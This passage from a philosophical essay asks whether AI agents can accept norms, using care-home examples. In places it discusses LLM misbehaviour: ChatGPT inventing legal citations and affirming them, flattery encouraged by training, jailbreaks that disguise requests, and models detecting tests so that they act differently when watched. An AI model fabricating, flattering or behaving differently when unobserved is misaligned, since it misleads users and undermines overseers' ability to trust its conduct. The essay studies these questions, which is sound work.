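The newcomer does not have to judge necessity herself if she can fetch the nurse. The philosopher Hilary Putnam argued in 1975 that we use words in a similar way. Most people can't tell gold from every lookalike, but they can talk about gold because they rely on others who can tell the difference. Bolam's case goes further, because responsible doctors' acceptance of a practice made it count as careful. An agent could comply with such a norm by finding out what those doctors accept.

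The agent would still need the skill to notice that a case calls for an expert and to describe it well enough for her to judge. If it notices 90% of such cases, describes 90% of those adequately, and the expert is then right 95% of the time, only 77% of the cases get a sound expert verdict. The newcomer who mistook the resident's agitation for aggression might have reported aggression, and received a good answer about aggression rather than agitation.

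The newcomer also needs to identify the experts without being one. In 2001, the philosopher Alvin Goldman listed five kinds of evidence she could use: how well the candidates argue, whether other experts agree with them, their credentials, their interests and biases, and their track records. Kahneman and Klein's conditions add a useful check on whether the work gives anyone the chance to learn. An agent with access to past records might apply these tests better than the newcomer could.

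An expert on one part of a question may not be an expert on the rest. Doctors know how likely an operation is to cause an injury, but not how much the patient would mind. In 2015 the UK Supreme Court held in *Montgomery* that doctors must tell patients about any risk that a reasonable person in the patient's position would think significant, even if other doctors don't usually disclose it. When deciding about restraint, the agent might ask the nurse about pain, and ask the resident or his family about risk.

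### Two witnesses who disagree

Experts may contradict each other, and some may not say what they think. *Normative Testimony and Belief Functions* (Olson and Forbus, 2024) presents a formal theory of learning norms from what people say. In its example, a visitor to an imaginary island society, the Flarps, wants to know whether they think people must wear shoes in public. Wearing shoes has exactly one of three statuses: obligatory, optional or impermissible.

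Mary, a Flarp, whispers in the library that the visitor doesn't have to wear shoes. This rules out "obligatory" but leaves the other two open, which Olson and Forbus call *omissible*. Later a barista called Demarcus, whose boss has just scolded him, shouts at a customer to put shoes on. The visitor estimates how likely each speaker is to be sincere by considering how often she herself would be truthful in that position, and gives Mary a probability of 0.9 and Demarcus 0.3.

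In ordinary probability, a 0.9 chance that shoes are omissible would mean a 0.1 chance that they are obligatory. Olson and Forbus use *Dempster–Shafer theory*, in which the remaining 0.1 counts for nothing in particular. It represents the possibility that Mary's remark was uninformative. Multiplying the weights gives four combinations:

| | Mary informative (0.9) | Mary uninformative (0.1) |
|---|---|---|
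| Demarcus informative (0.3) | contradiction: 0.27 | obligatory: 0.03 |
| Demarcus uninformative (0.7) | omissible: 0.63 | don't know: 0.07 |

The visitor discards the contradiction and divides the remaining weights by 0.73 (1 − 0.27) so that they add up to 1. "Omissible" gets 0.863, "obligatory" 0.041 and "don't know" 0.096. Her *belief* that shoes are omissible is 0.863. The claim's *plausibility*, which also includes the "don't know" weight, is 0.959. Olson and Forbus have her accept a norm when the average of belief and plausibility is at least 0.9. Here it is 0.911, so she accepts this one. If Demarcus had spoken freely and also earned 0.9, each claim would have had a belief of only 0.47, and she would have accepted neither.

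The order in which she hears the witnesses makes no difference, and repeating the same remark to herself adds nothing. Olson and Forbus also want no speaker to override everyone else, which requires a change to the standard method. The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh showed why with an example of two doctors. One is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis, the other is 99% sure of concussion, and both give a brain tumour 1%. The standard rule discards every contradiction, which makes a tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely. Olson and Forbus have the learner always reserve some doubt about each speaker. If she reserves a tenth of her belief, meningitis and concussion get 0.47 each and a tumour gets 0.01.

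The theory accounts for people's sincerity better than their expertise. A porter who honestly thinks the agitated man needs restraining would count for as much as an equally honest nurse, because the aim is to learn what a population believes. Olson and Forbus say that machines should not act on norms learned this way without explicit moral guardrails, and Olson (2025), in *A Formal Theory of Norms*, treats the safe adoption of norms as a separate problem. The theory also has what Olson and Forbus call a "cold start problem", since a machine that has never been under pressure from a boss has no experience from which to estimate how truthful Demarcus was.

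One could adapt it to expert norms by limiting the population to qualified people, or by discounting each speaker for competence as well as sincerity. Either change would need the kind of evidence Goldman listed. The learner would also have to check that the experts are independent. If two nurses each have a weight of 0.6 and both call restraint unnecessary, the rule raises the learner's belief to 1 − 0.4², or 0.84. That is too high if one nurse is only repeating what the other taught her.

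## Whether conforming to a norm is the same as having acquired it

After a year at the care home, our newcomer always knocks before entering a bedroom, and so does an agency worker who started the same week. She knocks because she thinks residents are entitled to it, while he knocks because he has noticed that the manager reprimands people who walk in. Both can predict what their colleagues will object to, and the records of their supervised shifts look the same.

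Hart described this difference in *The Concept of Law*. Someone who watches a road junction long enough can predict that cars will stop when the light turns red, much as people predict rain from clouds. For most drivers, though, the red light is a reason to stop and to criticise anyone who doesn't, and they accept that others may criticise them too. Hart called this the *internal point of view*. People can accept a rule out of long-term self-interest, tradition or a wish to do as others do, without approving of it morally. Hart also denied that they need to feel compelled. So a lack of feelings about a norm doesn't show that a machine hasn't accepted it.

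In *Wise Choices, Apt Feelings* (1990), the philosopher Allan Gibbard distinguished accepting a norm from being *in the grip* of one. His example was Stanley Milgram's experiments, in which many volunteers kept giving what they believed were painful electric shocks because an experimenter told them to. They accepted a norm against hurting people, but norms of cooperation and obedience had more influence on what they did. Gibbard closely ties acceptance to what someone would sincerely say in open discussion, where others can demand consistency. A person can therefore accept a norm and break it, or conform to one she would reject if she thought about it.

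### Three tests

Suppose the manager wants to know why people knock. She could check whether they do it when nobody will find out, whether they criticise colleagues who don't, and whether they change their verdict when someone gives them a good reason, such as that the resident was calling for help. Different motives would produce roughly these results:

| Why the worker knocks | Knocks when nobody will know | Criticises others | Responds to a good reason |
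|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of a reprimand | rarely | if it pays | if it affects the risk |
| Habit | usually | rarely | rarely |
| Copying colleagues | usually | if they do | if they do |
| Acceptance | usually | usually | usually |

The first test is good at detecting fear. If people who accept the norm knock on 95% of unobserved occasions and fearful people on 50%, knocking on five out of five such occasions multiplies the odds of acceptance over fear by (0.95/0.5)⁵, or about 25. But people who knock from habit may also do so 95% of the time, in which case no number of knocks will distinguish habit from acceptance.

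The worker must also *believe* that nobody will find out. If a reprimand is 20 times as bad for him as the effort of knocking, he will knock whenever he thinks the chance of discovery is above 5%. It may be hard to get an LLM's estimate that low, since it may detect a test or predict that someone will read its logs. A better experiment would vary the chance of discovery and measure how much the agent's behaviour changes.

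Varying a norm's legitimacy could help separate acceptance from habit. Giulia Andrighetto and colleagues reported in 2015 that people are more willing to follow a norm when nobody is watching if they regard others' expectations as legitimate. If a manager introduced a pointless rule to benefit her brother's business and people later learned why, those who had followed it only because they thought it legitimate should stop, while those who followed it from habit would probably carry on.

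Criticizing violators is weak evidence that an agent has acquired a norm if the agent gains from the criticism. Köster and colleagues trained berry-gathering agents that learned to punish violators accurately because each hit earned them points. An LLM may also express disapproval because disapproval is common in its training text. Criticism is stronger evidence when the critic loses something by making it, and when she applies the same standard to her friends and herself.

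The third test needs a control, because an LLM that changes its verdict may only be giving in to pressure. Suppose it changes its verdict in 80% of cases when it is told that the resident was calling for help, and in 70% when the user merely insists that the verdict is wrong. Then the reason itself accounts for only about 10 percentage points.

### Standards for artificial agents

Bertram Malle, Paul Bello and Matthias Scheutz proposed a strict standard for complying with a norm in *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019). They define a norm as an instruction to perform or avoid a type of action in a given context, provided that enough people in the community follow it and demand that others do too. People in a café queue for coffee and put milk in it, but they only demand that others queue, so only queueing is a norm. On their account, an agent complying with a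 norm must know that both conditions hold and try to follow the instruction because they hold.

They argue that an artificial agent would need to:

- distinguish prescriptions, prohibitions and permissions, and connect each to its planning;
- recognise which context it is in;
- estimate how many people follow a norm;
- estimate how strongly they demand it, from "frowned upon" to "forbidden";
- use those strengths to resolve conflicts between norms;
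- organise its norms so that a setting brings the relevant ones to mind.

Which norms apply depends heavily on context. When researchers asked people which norms applied in everyday scenes, such as a boardroom or a jogging path, 95% of the prescriptions were specific to the scene. The researchers represent how strongly a norm demands an action with a number from 0 (prohibited) through 0.5 (optional) to 1 (prescribed).

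Like Arnold and Scheutz, they object that systems that learn only what people do or reward cannot tell norms from desires or convenience. They suggest that agents consider what people give up, as Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's learner does. They recommend giving agents a starting set of norms and letting them learn more through instruction, observation and social approval or disapproval.

Current LLMs can state norms and describe conflicts between them, which the systems Malle and colleagues criticised could not. But an LLM can state a norm that has little influence on its conduct, as in the simulated errands of Zhao and colleagues. The word "because" in the definition suggests a further test. If the staff stop queueing by the wall and stop expecting it of each other, an agent that complied because of that behaviour and those expectations should stop too. The test works for the snack queue, but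 the nurse who would never humiliate a resident, whatever her colleagues did, would fail it even though she treats the norm as a reason. The definition therefore fits social norms better than it fits acceptance in general.

In a research agenda on AI and democracy published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Gillian Hadfield and her colleagues put more weight on conduct. They distinguish normative *competence*, which an agent can have purely to avoid sanctions, from normative *compliance*, which means voluntarily following a community's classifications even when punishment is unlikely. They describe a competent agent as "effective" and a compliant agent as "trustworthy."

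Hadfield and colleagues draw on Adam Smith's *impartial spectator*, an imaginary fair-minded observer who Smith thought helps us judge our own conduct. Smith's moral person wants to avoid deserving blame, whether or not anyone blames her. Hadfield and colleagues measure something similar with *sanction regret*, the number of sanctionable acts an agent commits beyond what it would commit under the community's established pattern, with later acts counting for less.

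Suppose a night-shift robot takes 12 forbidden shortcuts in 100 shifts, while an agent that followed the established pattern would take two. Each shortcut saves effort worth 1 point, and staff notice only one and impose a 5-point sanction. The robot's shortcuts earn it 12 − 5 = 7 points, so it looks very competent. Its sanction regret, ignoring the adjustment for timing, is 12 − 2 = 10, which shows that it is not compliant.

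Sanction regret is a useful measure of trustworthiness, but it does not measure motives. A robot that followed every rule from habit would have a regret of zero. A worker who broke a bad rule to challenge it would have the same regret as one who broke it out of laziness, although the agenda lists the ability to distinguish deliberate challenges from unintended misbehaviour as one that agents need. The measure also compares conduct with the community's verdicts, whereas Smith's spectator could object to something the whole community accepts. In the home where everybody talks over residents' heads, a worker who did the same would have a regret of zero, but an impartial spectator might still blame her.

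### Appropriateness as pattern completion

Joel Leibo and colleagues explain human norm-following without starting from rules or rewards. They set out their theory at length in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and have developed it in later papers. In *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026), Leibo, Vezhnevets, Diaz and colleagues model people as having minds organised somewhat like LLMs. A person has absorbed many patterns from her culture and acts by completing the one that fits her situation, as if answering the question "What does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

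The newcomer knocks at a bedroom door without calculating anything, because she is completing a pattern about care workers and closed doors. Leibo and colleagues call norms of this kind *implicit* and associate them with long-term memory. If she rings because a sign on the door reads "Please ring", she follows an *explicit* norm, which they associate with adapting to the immediate context, as an LLM adapts to its prompt. They argue that their account explains why norms are often arbitrary and automatic, vary with context, change over time and are supported by sanctions. Rational-choice theories such as Bicchieri's assume that people have preferences over outcomes, an assumption Leibo and colleagues try to do without.

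If they are right, conforming to a norm and accepting it differ less than Hart's example suggests. The newcomer's criticism of a colleague, her apology when she forgets to knock and her reasons for knocking could all be completions of learned patterns, and an LLM might produce them in a similar way. This is compatible with much of what Hart thought. A driver who stops at a red light without thinking can still take the internal point of view, as long as she would treat the light as a standard if the matter came up.

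The theory is harder to apply to people who reject a pattern. A worker who grows up with nicknames for residents and comes to find the nicknames degrading might be completing a different pattern, about how adults address each other. But the theory could explain almost any behaviour this way after the event. To test it, researchers would have to predict which of two conflicting patterns a person will complete.

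### Sarma's argument

Other researchers think that no amount of correct behaviour could show that an LLM has acquired a norm. In *Agency and Architectural Limits*, Sarma (2026) compares an LLM to a courtroom recording. The recording can contain a witness's exact words, but only the witness can keep or break a duty to tell the truth.

The argument is about systems whose training maximises a single number. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings as a score, and further training makes high-scoring answers more likely. In plainer words than Sarma's, the argument runs as follows:

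1. Norms govern an agent only if it can treat some boundaries as impermissible to cross, whatever it would gain by crossing them.
2. The agent also needs a mechanism that halts what it is doing when something threatens such a boundary. Detecting the threat must trigger the mechanism directly, without any comparison of expected rewards.
3. Training on a single reward puts all values on one scale, so the trained system will cross any boundary for a large enough gain.
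4. Such a system always continues with its highest-scoring option, so it cannot halt in the required sense.
5. Therefore norms cannot govern such a system, however large or capable it becomes.

Sarma applies this to the lawyers in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented. When they asked whether the cases were real, it said they were. Sarma thinks an agent governed by norms of evidence would have stopped, because it had no grounds for the claim, whereas an optimiser produces the most likely or best-rewarded answer. On this view, invented facts, flattery and explanations that do not reflect how a model reached its answer are permanent features of such systems, which further training can only hide.

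The first premise is implausible for most social norms. Staff wake residents for essential medicine, and let a wheelchair user wait away from the wall. Malle, Bello and Scheutz give norms different strengths so that an agent can decide which to break when it cannot keep them all. Sarma requires only that *some* boundaries be absolute, but a worker with no absolute boundaries could still treat every norm as a serious reason, and criticise herself for breaking one. A boundary does already include its exceptions, so the real rule is never to wake residents without sufficient cause, but deciding whether a cause is sufficient usually involves weighing one thing against another.

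Sarma supports the second premise with a regress argument. A monitor that works by reasoning depends on the same capacity it is supposed to check, so it needs a second monitor, which needs a third, and so on. Only something like the pain that makes us pull a hand off a hot stove would end the regress. But a monitor doesn't have to be infallible to be useful, and reflexes can fail too. If a process goes wrong 10% of the time and a monitor independently misses 10% of those errors, errors get through only 1% of the time.

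It is also unclear how a reflex could protect an interpretive norm. To recognise that it is degrading to clap when a resident finishes her lunch, one has to understand adulthood, care and condescension. Perhaps an experienced nurse sees this without reasoning step by step. But a neural network might learn to do the same, and Sarma would then need another reason to say that only the nurse has the right kind of alarm.

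Sarma also argues that critics who demand proof of the distinction between norms and rules refute themselves, because their demand relies on norms of evidence. At most, this shows that the critics accept some norms, not that accepting them requires absolute boundaries or a special alarm.

### What training on a single reward settles

The third premise confuses how a system is trained with how it makes decisions afterwards. During RLHF, the reward determines how the numbers in the network change. After training, an LLM normally calculates a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and picks one, without using the reward. The reward helps explain the numbers the network ends up with, but networks that work quite differently could earn the same reward.

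Suppose the care home pays bonuses based on how undisturbed residents feel, and keeps the workers who earn the most. Some workers knock to get the bonus, and others knock because they think residents are entitled to it. The scheme favours both kinds, so the manager can't tell from it which kind she has. It still affects who stays, because if residents also give high marks for flattery, she will end up with more flatterers. Training on human approval similarly encourages LLMs to agree with users. This is a good reason to distrust their verdicts, but it doesn't show that they can only agree.

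Sarma also relies on the final step, in which the system picks its highest-scoring output. This step restricts the system's behaviour very little, because any system that always does something definite maximises some score, such as one that gives 1 to whatever it does and 0 to everything else. A nurse who never restrained anyone without medical need would maximise a score of that kind. Halting can also be an option, since an LLM can stop writing, refuse or say that it doesn't know. Sarma replies that it then halts only because halting scored best, but the question of what determines the score remains.

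Putting values on one scale does not always make them tradeable. In Sarma's example, accuracy contributes 100 points to the reward and user satisfaction contributes 10, and the system gives up accuracy as soon as it can get 101 points of satisfaction. But if satisfaction is capped at 10 points, it can never outweigh accuracy. Sarma would call this a heavily weighted preference rather than a real boundary, but an outsider could not tell which it was from any choice the system would ever face.

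Sarma also cites *jailbreaks*, prompts that get an LLM to comply with requests it would normally refuse, as evidence that its refusals are only weighted preferences. Some jailbreaks may work by outweighing a preference, but others may work by disguising the request. A thief who poses as a doctor can get a nurse to hand over medicine without persuading her that any benefit is worth breaking the rule. Researchers could tell these cases apart by checking whether the model still classifies the request as harmful when it complies.

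### Learning norms in order of priority

In *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour* (2025), Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan of TU Wien show mathematically how training on a single reward can produce strict priorities. They train agents to follow norms that a designer has written in a formal logic. Their *ordered normative restraining bolts*, named after a device in *Star Wars* that makes droids obey, work in four steps.

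1. The designer describes what counts as violating each norm, and ranks the norms.
2. A small program tracks each norm and adds a penalty whenever the agent violates it. It keeps track of past events, so it can handle duties with deadlines.
3. An algorithm calculates how large each norm's penalty must be for the ranking to hold.
4. The agent learns by trial and error to maximise its ordinary reward minus all the penalties.

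The best policy for this single total provably respects the ranking. It minimizes the expected number of violations of the top norm, with later violations counting for less. Among the policies that do this, it has the fewest violations of the second norm, and so on down the ranking, with the ordinary reward considered last.

Suitable penalties exist because a small world allows only finitely many policies that pick a definite action in each state. Suppose any policy that does worse on the top norm than the best one has at least 0.01 more expected violations, and everything else combined differs by at most 50 points between policies. A penalty above 50/0.01 = 5,000 points per violation then guarantees that nothing else outweighs the top norm.

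The test agent was a merchant who gathers wood and ore and sells them at a market. Its first duty was to reach the market before sunset, and its second was to avoid areas with bandits. When its only duty was to avoid bandits, the merchant circled near its home until time ran out, because the only way to the market led through a dangerous area. With both duties in the right order, it crossed that area but avoided another dangerous one, even though the route through it offered more resources.

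In another test, the merchant had to surrender its goods if bandits attacked it in an area it should have avoided. This is a *contrary-to-duty* obligation, which applies only after someone has broken another norm. The merchant surrendered its goods in the area it was forced to cross and avoided the other. The researchers could also change the norms without retraining the merchant from scratch. In one test, a ban on cutting wood gained an exception after 15 steps, and the merchant passed the first tree and cut the second.

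Sarma anticipates an appeal to ranked values and objects that a system must at some point decide it has enough of the first value before turning to the second, which makes the first tradeable. But the merchant never makes that decision, because it considers the lower norm only to choose between policies that do equally well on the higher one. The proof therefore refutes the claim that a single reward *always* makes boundaries tradeable. It does not cover worlds where the stakes are unlimited or the differences between policies can be arbitrarily small, because there may then be no finite penalty that is large enough. The method also takes a lot of computation. Finding penalties for the merchant's two ranked duties took about two and a half hours and up to 256 gigabytes of memory.

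Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler, in *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* (2026), replaced that calculation with a search so they could train neural networks to play *Pac-Man*. Players normally earn points by eating ghosts. Agents trained without norms ate about 3.7 ghosts per game, while those trained not to eat ghosts ate fewer than 0.01.

The researchers then added a higher-ranked duty to eat a ghost before reaching 100 points. With one learning algorithm, agents violated this duty in 3.6% of games and ate about 1.03 ghosts per game, close to the minimum it required. With another, they violated it in 41% of games and played very badly. When learning from images of the game, agents did not learn to handle the conflict at all.

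Neufeld and colleagues gave up strict priority between norms in this study, partly because it can lead to absurd results. If avoiding collisions has absolute priority and a self-driving car cannot crash in its garage, it will never leave the garage, however small the risk on the road. They instead let a large improvement in compliance with a lower norm outweigh a slight decline in compliance with a higher one. In one set of games, making the priority stricter improved compliance with the top norm only marginally and made compliance with the lower norm much worse. This also counts against Sarma's first premise, because an agent that never traded safety for anything else would be useless as a driver.

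The merchant and the *Pac-Man* player show only that strict priorities are compatible with a single reward. They are not examples of norm acceptance. The designers supplied the norms, their ranking and the definition of a violation, and the agents cannot criticise anyone or consider whether the sunset rule is a good one.

### Whether brains would pass

Evolution selected human brains for reproductive success, and some neuroscientists think that brains continually minimise a single quantity related to prediction error. If optimising a single quantity ruled out being governed by norms, people might be ruled out too. Sarma replies that evolution produced mechanisms that work by their own rules rather than by calculating reproductive success. For example, areas at the front of the brain can override impulses towards reward.

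That is a good reply, but it also applies to trained networks. Training, too, selects mechanisms that earned a reward in the past, and those mechanisms need not calculate the reward when they operate. Sarma would have to show that trained networks, unlike brains, have no mechanism that could override the pursuit of reward. The training method alone does not show this, just as natural selection alone does not show that people lack such a mechanism.

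The theory that brains minimise prediction error raises a harder problem for Sarma's test. Sarma accepts that the theory could explain how an alarm arises, but says that real norm-governance requires something outside minimisation. If the theory were a complete account of the brain, people would fail the test. Most of us would then conclude that the test was flawed, since people do criticise themselves, keep promises when doing so disadvantages them, and change their minds for reasons.

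Sarma also thinks that observers can show that a system lacks the required mechanism but can never show that it has one, even in people. The evidence that LLMs lack it is that they flatter, invent facts and produce after-the-fact justifications, all of which are common in people. Sarma takes these failures as a sign that an LLM lacks the capacity, but counts them in a person as a failure to use a capacity she has. The failures alone can't justify this difference. Sarma's practical advice, that someone with the relevant expertise should have enough time to check an LLM's important outputs properly, is easier to defend because fluent writing makes mistakes hard to notice.

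### What would count as evidence

Much of the evidence about current models does not test whether they accept norms. Strimling and colleagues measured how well models predict people's ratings. The newcomers tested by Li and colleagues lost points for every violation and could not criticise anyone, so even a perfect score would not have shown that they were doing more than avoiding sanctions. The fine-tuning experiments by DiSorbo and colleagues come a little closer to testing acceptance, since models trained on people's explanations made more human-like decisions in unrelated scenarios. This is some evidence that the models had learned to use reasons, although they might also have become more lenient in general.

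A better study would follow one norm across everything an agent does. Suppose a care-home robot must knock before entering a bedroom. Researchers could give the robot a reason not to knock and vary the chance that anyone would find out. If it entered without knocking 2% of the time when discovery was certain and 3% when discovery was nearly impossible, the risk of discovery would explain very little of its behavior, but it would explain most of it if the rate rose to 40%.

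The same study could include cases where the robot has to report its own mistake or a colleague who helps it with its work. Some users would then give it good reasons to make an exception, while others would only insist. An agent that accepts the norm should make the exception mainly for users who give good reasons, and make it again the next time the same reason applies but nobody mentions it. It should also correctly predict what would change its mind.

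With a neural network, researchers can also look for the internal activity that represents the norm and then alter it. If this changed what the robot said about knocking but not whether it knocked, its words and its conduct would have separate sources. The robot would then resemble Milgram's volunteers, whose stated principles did not control what they did. If the alteration changed the robot's conduct, its criticism of others and its response to reasons together, that would be evidence that a single standard was guiding all three. Sarma is right that representing a norm internally is different from being able to enforce it, but this experiment would test what the representation does.

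Such results would come in degrees and differ between norms, as they do for people. The robot might accept the norm about knocking, follow the snack queue out of habit, and only predict the staff's judgments about dignity.
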